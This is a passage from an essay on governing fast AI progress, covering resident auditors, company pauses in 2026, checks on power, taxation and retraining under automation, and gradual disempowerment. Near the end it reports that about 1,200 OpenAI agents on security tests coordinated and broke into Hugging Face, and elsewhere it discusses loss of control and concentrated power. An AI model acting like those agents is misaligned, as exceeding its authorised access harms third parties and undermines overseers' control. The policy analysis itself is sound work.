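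Auditors could also test a system before the company uses it internally, or work inside the company permanently. Chan and colleagues compare permanent auditors to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, who work at power stations. The strictest rules would apply only to companies with the most capable AI researchers, so a small firm with a customer-service chatbot wouldn't need a resident auditor.

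If progress were fast, a permanent inspector would be much more useful than occasional visits. METR's examination of Anthropic took 11 weeks. At ten times today's pace, AI would advance as much in that time as it now does in more than two years, and the published findings would describe models the company had long since replaced.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't fully kept the promise, because they have trade secrets to protect. Government inspectors with a legal duty of confidentiality might get better access. The public would then have to trust the inspectors' conclusions without seeing the evidence, as it already must with METR's redacted report.

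### Controlling the pace and preparing for the effects

Governments could make a company prove that its safeguards are adequate before it trains or deploys a more capable system. They could also limit how much capabilities increase within a given period. Chan and colleagues suggest closer oversight of data centres that run automated research, with procedures agreed in advance for stopping particular jobs. They also want tools for checking whether companies and countries are keeping an agreement, because a company that suspects its rivals of cheating has a strong reason to cheat too.

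They concede that such powers could be abused. For example, a badly designed law could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. The risk is greater if officials can act on secret evidence, since the other companies couldn't show that they had been treated unfairly. Public criteria and a right of appeal would help, but appeals take time. At the tenfold pace, a six-month court case would span as much progress as five years does today.

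Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that slower progress would delay benefits such as medical cures. If a new treatment would save 200,000 lives a year, getting it six months later would mean 100,000 more deaths. But that figure holds only if AI progress determines when the treatment arrives. If hospitals are still testing earlier drugs and have no room for new trials, a pause in AI research might delay the treatment by much less.

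Preparations would include emergency plans for mass unemployment, international conflict or loss of control over AI, and exercises to rehearse them. Government agencies could use AI to speed up their own work. Chan and colleagues also want more spending on defences against biological attack, because AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture, transport and inject vaccines.

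Defence can be slow even when the work is digital. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a security project. The slowest step in cyber defence used to be finding flaws, and is now fixing them. Institutions would be sensible to start with the preparations that AI will be least able to speed up later, such as building vaccine factories, training inspectors and negotiating treaties.

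### Checks on power

Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could severely erode checks on power. Courts, legislatures, rival companies and foreign governments can restrain one another only while none can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the rest. A country could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals might threaten or attack it to prevent this. People with secret access to the best systems could also use them to manipulate important officials.

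Automating the state could remove a check on leaders, who now depend on other people to carry out their orders. Today, a president who wanted to stop a city's residents from voting would need clerks to change the records, police to close the polling stations and lawyers to defend the order in court, and any of them might refuse or tell a journalist. If software did all of this work, the president would need the cooperation of only the few people who controlled it. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest requiring government AI systems to follow the law and giving citizens access to AI that can detect and document abuses.

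They also give two reasons why the danger might be smaller. Capabilities could spread to rivals quickly enough to prevent anyone from dominating, and in some fields AI might help defenders more than attackers. The close competition between AI companies so far supports the first reason. But that competition wouldn't protect citizens from a government that automated its own police, even if it bought the software from several suppliers.

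### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on nuclear arms control. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American, doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down and thought Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to keep going at full speed. In a September essay, Amodei called for evaluators inside AI companies, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and cooperation with China on safety.

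President Trump rejected the idea. Duster (2026) reports in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* that he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that wouldn't happen. He said the only safeguard the country needed was a smart president, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China, and that he and his allies consider the safety concerns exaggerated or self-serving. The companies calling for rules could benefit if smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply, but that doesn't settle whether the rules would make AI safer.

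The companies have paused some of their own work. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants the industry to slow down enough to manage the risks.

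At the rate METR measured inside Anthropic, a six-week delay means losing a little over three points of progress on the company's capability index. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic is continuing research on a smaller scale, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others, which could slow progress after the delay ends. Investors weren't alarmed, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. However, the shares had fallen the week before and may have been recovering anyway.

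In a smaller but more unusual commitment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

Such a rule would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. Suppose a company needs 90 days to get from one model to the next and does no research while it waits. A 14-day wait would slow its progress by 13%, and a 90-day wait would slow it by half. If automated research cut that 90 days to 14, the shorter wait would slow progress by half and the longer one by 87%. The rule would therefore have its greatest effect during an intelligence explosion. In practice, the rule would slow research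 less than these figures suggest, because people and older models would keep working. A company could also avoid the wait by releasing many small updates and claiming that none of them advanced the frontier.

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety improves, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and developers would have to prove their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kahn's *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (2026) had described Pachocki's version of this idea six days before OpenAI's proposal.

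Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute, which makes it attractive for an agreement between rivals. But Gwern's objection applies here too, because the trend in perplexity may not predict when a model will become dangerous. Post-training can also make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit based on perplexity would therefore need other tests too, as OpenAI accepts.

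Critics of slowing American AI development often argue that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't copy them. Chinese developers train their models on the output of American models and use methods that American companies have already tested. If American companies held back every new model for six months, Chinese developers would wait longer for something to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Restricting computing power or automated research in the US would shrink its lead, but probably not eliminate it.

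This weakens the objection considerably, at least for short delays. However, delaying a model's release doesn't stop anyone from stealing it. One of Amodei's main reasons for Anthropic's delay is to better protect model weights, the files that contain everything a model has learned.

Mowshowitz worries that Amodei's proposals are too weak. A company could write a risk report that met the letter of the law but revealed little, and he says Anthropic already has one safety document for California's law and another that it takes more seriously. But Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model that is too dangerous, which would be much harder to evade than a duty to publish a report.

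The Business Times reports that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections have made Congress more likely to pass safety legislation. So far, though, all the company pauses have been voluntary, and each company decides for itself when it is safe to restart. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position and that it doesn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

### Income, taxes and retraining

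Incremental automation may require governments to support people whose work is disappearing while losing the taxes those people used to pay. Personal income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and most of that money comes from wages. Unlike a sudden superintelligence, however, incremental automation would not require officials to stop a training run at short notice.

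Imagine an economy with an output of 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to profits. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%, raising 24 in total. Automation then halves wages to 30, and the government decides to replace the lost 30 in full as well as continuing its other spending of 24. The tax it needs on profits depends heavily on whether automation also raises output:

| | Output | Wages | Profits | Tax needed on profits |
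|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60 | 40 | 15% |
| Wages halve, output stays the same | 100 | 30 | 70 | 64% |
| Wages halve, output doubles | 200 | 30 | 170 | 26% |

Income support is hardest to afford when machines are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace. If robots produced an economic boom, a fairly ordinary tax rate could fund the same support. Even then, owners could move their profits to lower-tax countries, and governments would need a way to pay millions of people who had never claimed benefits.

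Retraining can help, but it works slowly. Benjamin Hyman's 2018 study *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* followed American workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Those who retrained gave up about $10,000 in income during their courses, but over ten years they earned a total of about $50,000 more than similar workers. The yearly benefit had faded by then. This is a good return if the new occupation lasts ten years. If AI can do the work after two years, many people will have lost income while training for another job that disappears.

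Retraining therefore suits slow automation much better than a rapid transition. Even when automation is slow, it may fail older workers, who have less time to recover the cost. The adults who did badly after tractors arrived might have gained more from a pension than from retraining.

Automation also changes workers' bargaining power. A strike works because the employer can't operate without the strikers, so workers lose influence as machines replace them. But the last people doing an essential task may gain influence for a while. If robots do everything in a warehouse except repair the sorting machine, the three people who repair it can shut the warehouse down by striking. Their high wages, though, give the company a strong reason to automate repairs next.

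Workers get the best terms if they negotiate before employers automate their work. In 1960, when shipping containers were still new, the dockers' union on the US West Coast agreed to let employers mechanise in return for protection against layoffs for its established members and a fund that helped to pay for their early retirement. The union could demand this because it could still stop the ports. Office workers whom AI may replace are often not in a union, and many couldn't stop their employer's work even for a day.

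### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that small improvements in AI could eventually deprive humanity of its influence over the economy, culture and governments, even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that institutions serve people partly because they need human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to consider what people want. People will still vote and choose what to buy, but they will have less power to back up those choices.

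Competition would make gradual automation hard to stop. A company that keeps human managers may lose business to one with faster and cheaper AI managers, and a country that refuses to automate may fall behind its rivals, so each decision to automate could be sensible for the people making it. The changes would also reinforce one another, because companies that profit from AI could pay for political campaigns and media that favour more automation. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become permanent.

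A government that gets its money from oil depends less on taxpayers, and several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little say in politics. Income support could similarly keep people comfortable without giving them any means of resisting a later cut.

Norway is a counterexample, since it has enormous oil revenues and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy long before it found oil, and its government still needs its citizens' work. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive a change in where the money comes from. It is weaker evidence about a country where machines do nearly all the work.

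Retired people show that political influence doesn't depend only on economic usefulness. They do little paid work and rarely strike, yet politicians in many democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions because they vote in large numbers. Pensioners do have an advantage that displaced workers might lack. Most workers expect to retire and want the pension system to last, while the owners of automated companies wouldn't expect to live on income support.

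Another objection is that if everyone had a trustworthy AI adviser, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise to defend their interests. But a warning doesn't remove the competitive pressure to automate. A shopkeeper's adviser might correctly predict that automation will weaken the whole town, but she would still lose customers if she were the only one who refused to automate.

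Ownership could also protect people, since shareholders can replace managers even if they do no work themselves. This works well for people with substantial shares but does little for those who own nothing, which is a reason to spread ownership more widely before wages fall.

Kulveit and colleagues argue convincingly that automation would weaken some of the incentives that protect ordinary people. Their claim that the loss would be permanent is much less certain, because people would start with votes, property and control of the state, and would have years to use them. Whether the loss became permanent would depend on whether they acted in time.

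### Whether gradual change gives people time

Gradual change can be hard to notice. An occupation that shrinks by 2% a year loses a third of its jobs in 20 years, but no single year's loss looks like an emergency. The cause may also be unclear, as it is for the employment gap among young people in jobs exposed to AI. A government that waits for economists to agree may wait most of a decade.

People also fail to act on warnings they have noticed. The EU had known since 2024 that its duties for high-risk AI systems would start in August 2026, and it still didn't have the standards ready. Slow progress in AI wouldn't have solved that problem, because the deadline was fixed and publicly known.

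A sudden crisis can produce a faster response. In March 2020, two weeks after the president declared the pandemic a national emergency, the US Congress passed a $2 trillion relief package that added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Many state benefit offices then struggled to process the claims. Legislators can evidently act within weeks when they see the harm, but the money reaches people quickly only if the offices and computer systems already work.

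AI has already caused a smaller crisis of this kind. In July 2026, OpenAI assigned about 1,200 agents to separate security tests. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Within about two months, OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and Anthropic's chief executive had called for the whole industry to slow down. These responses required no new law, but they don't bind companies that disagree.

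Governments could make some responses automatic. A US programme already extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level, without a new vote in Congress. Automation might not trigger it, because someone who gives up looking for work no longer counts as unemployed, and many farm workers displaced by tractors left the labour force. A trigger based on the share of adults in work would account for people who stop looking.

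The same approach could work for a rapid transition, since Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. For example, a law could require outside supervision once AI had doubled the pace of a company's research. But the estimate of that pace would have to be reliable. Whether such a law took effect for Anthropic could have depended on whether the regulator had read the public or the private version of the company's August 2026 risk report.
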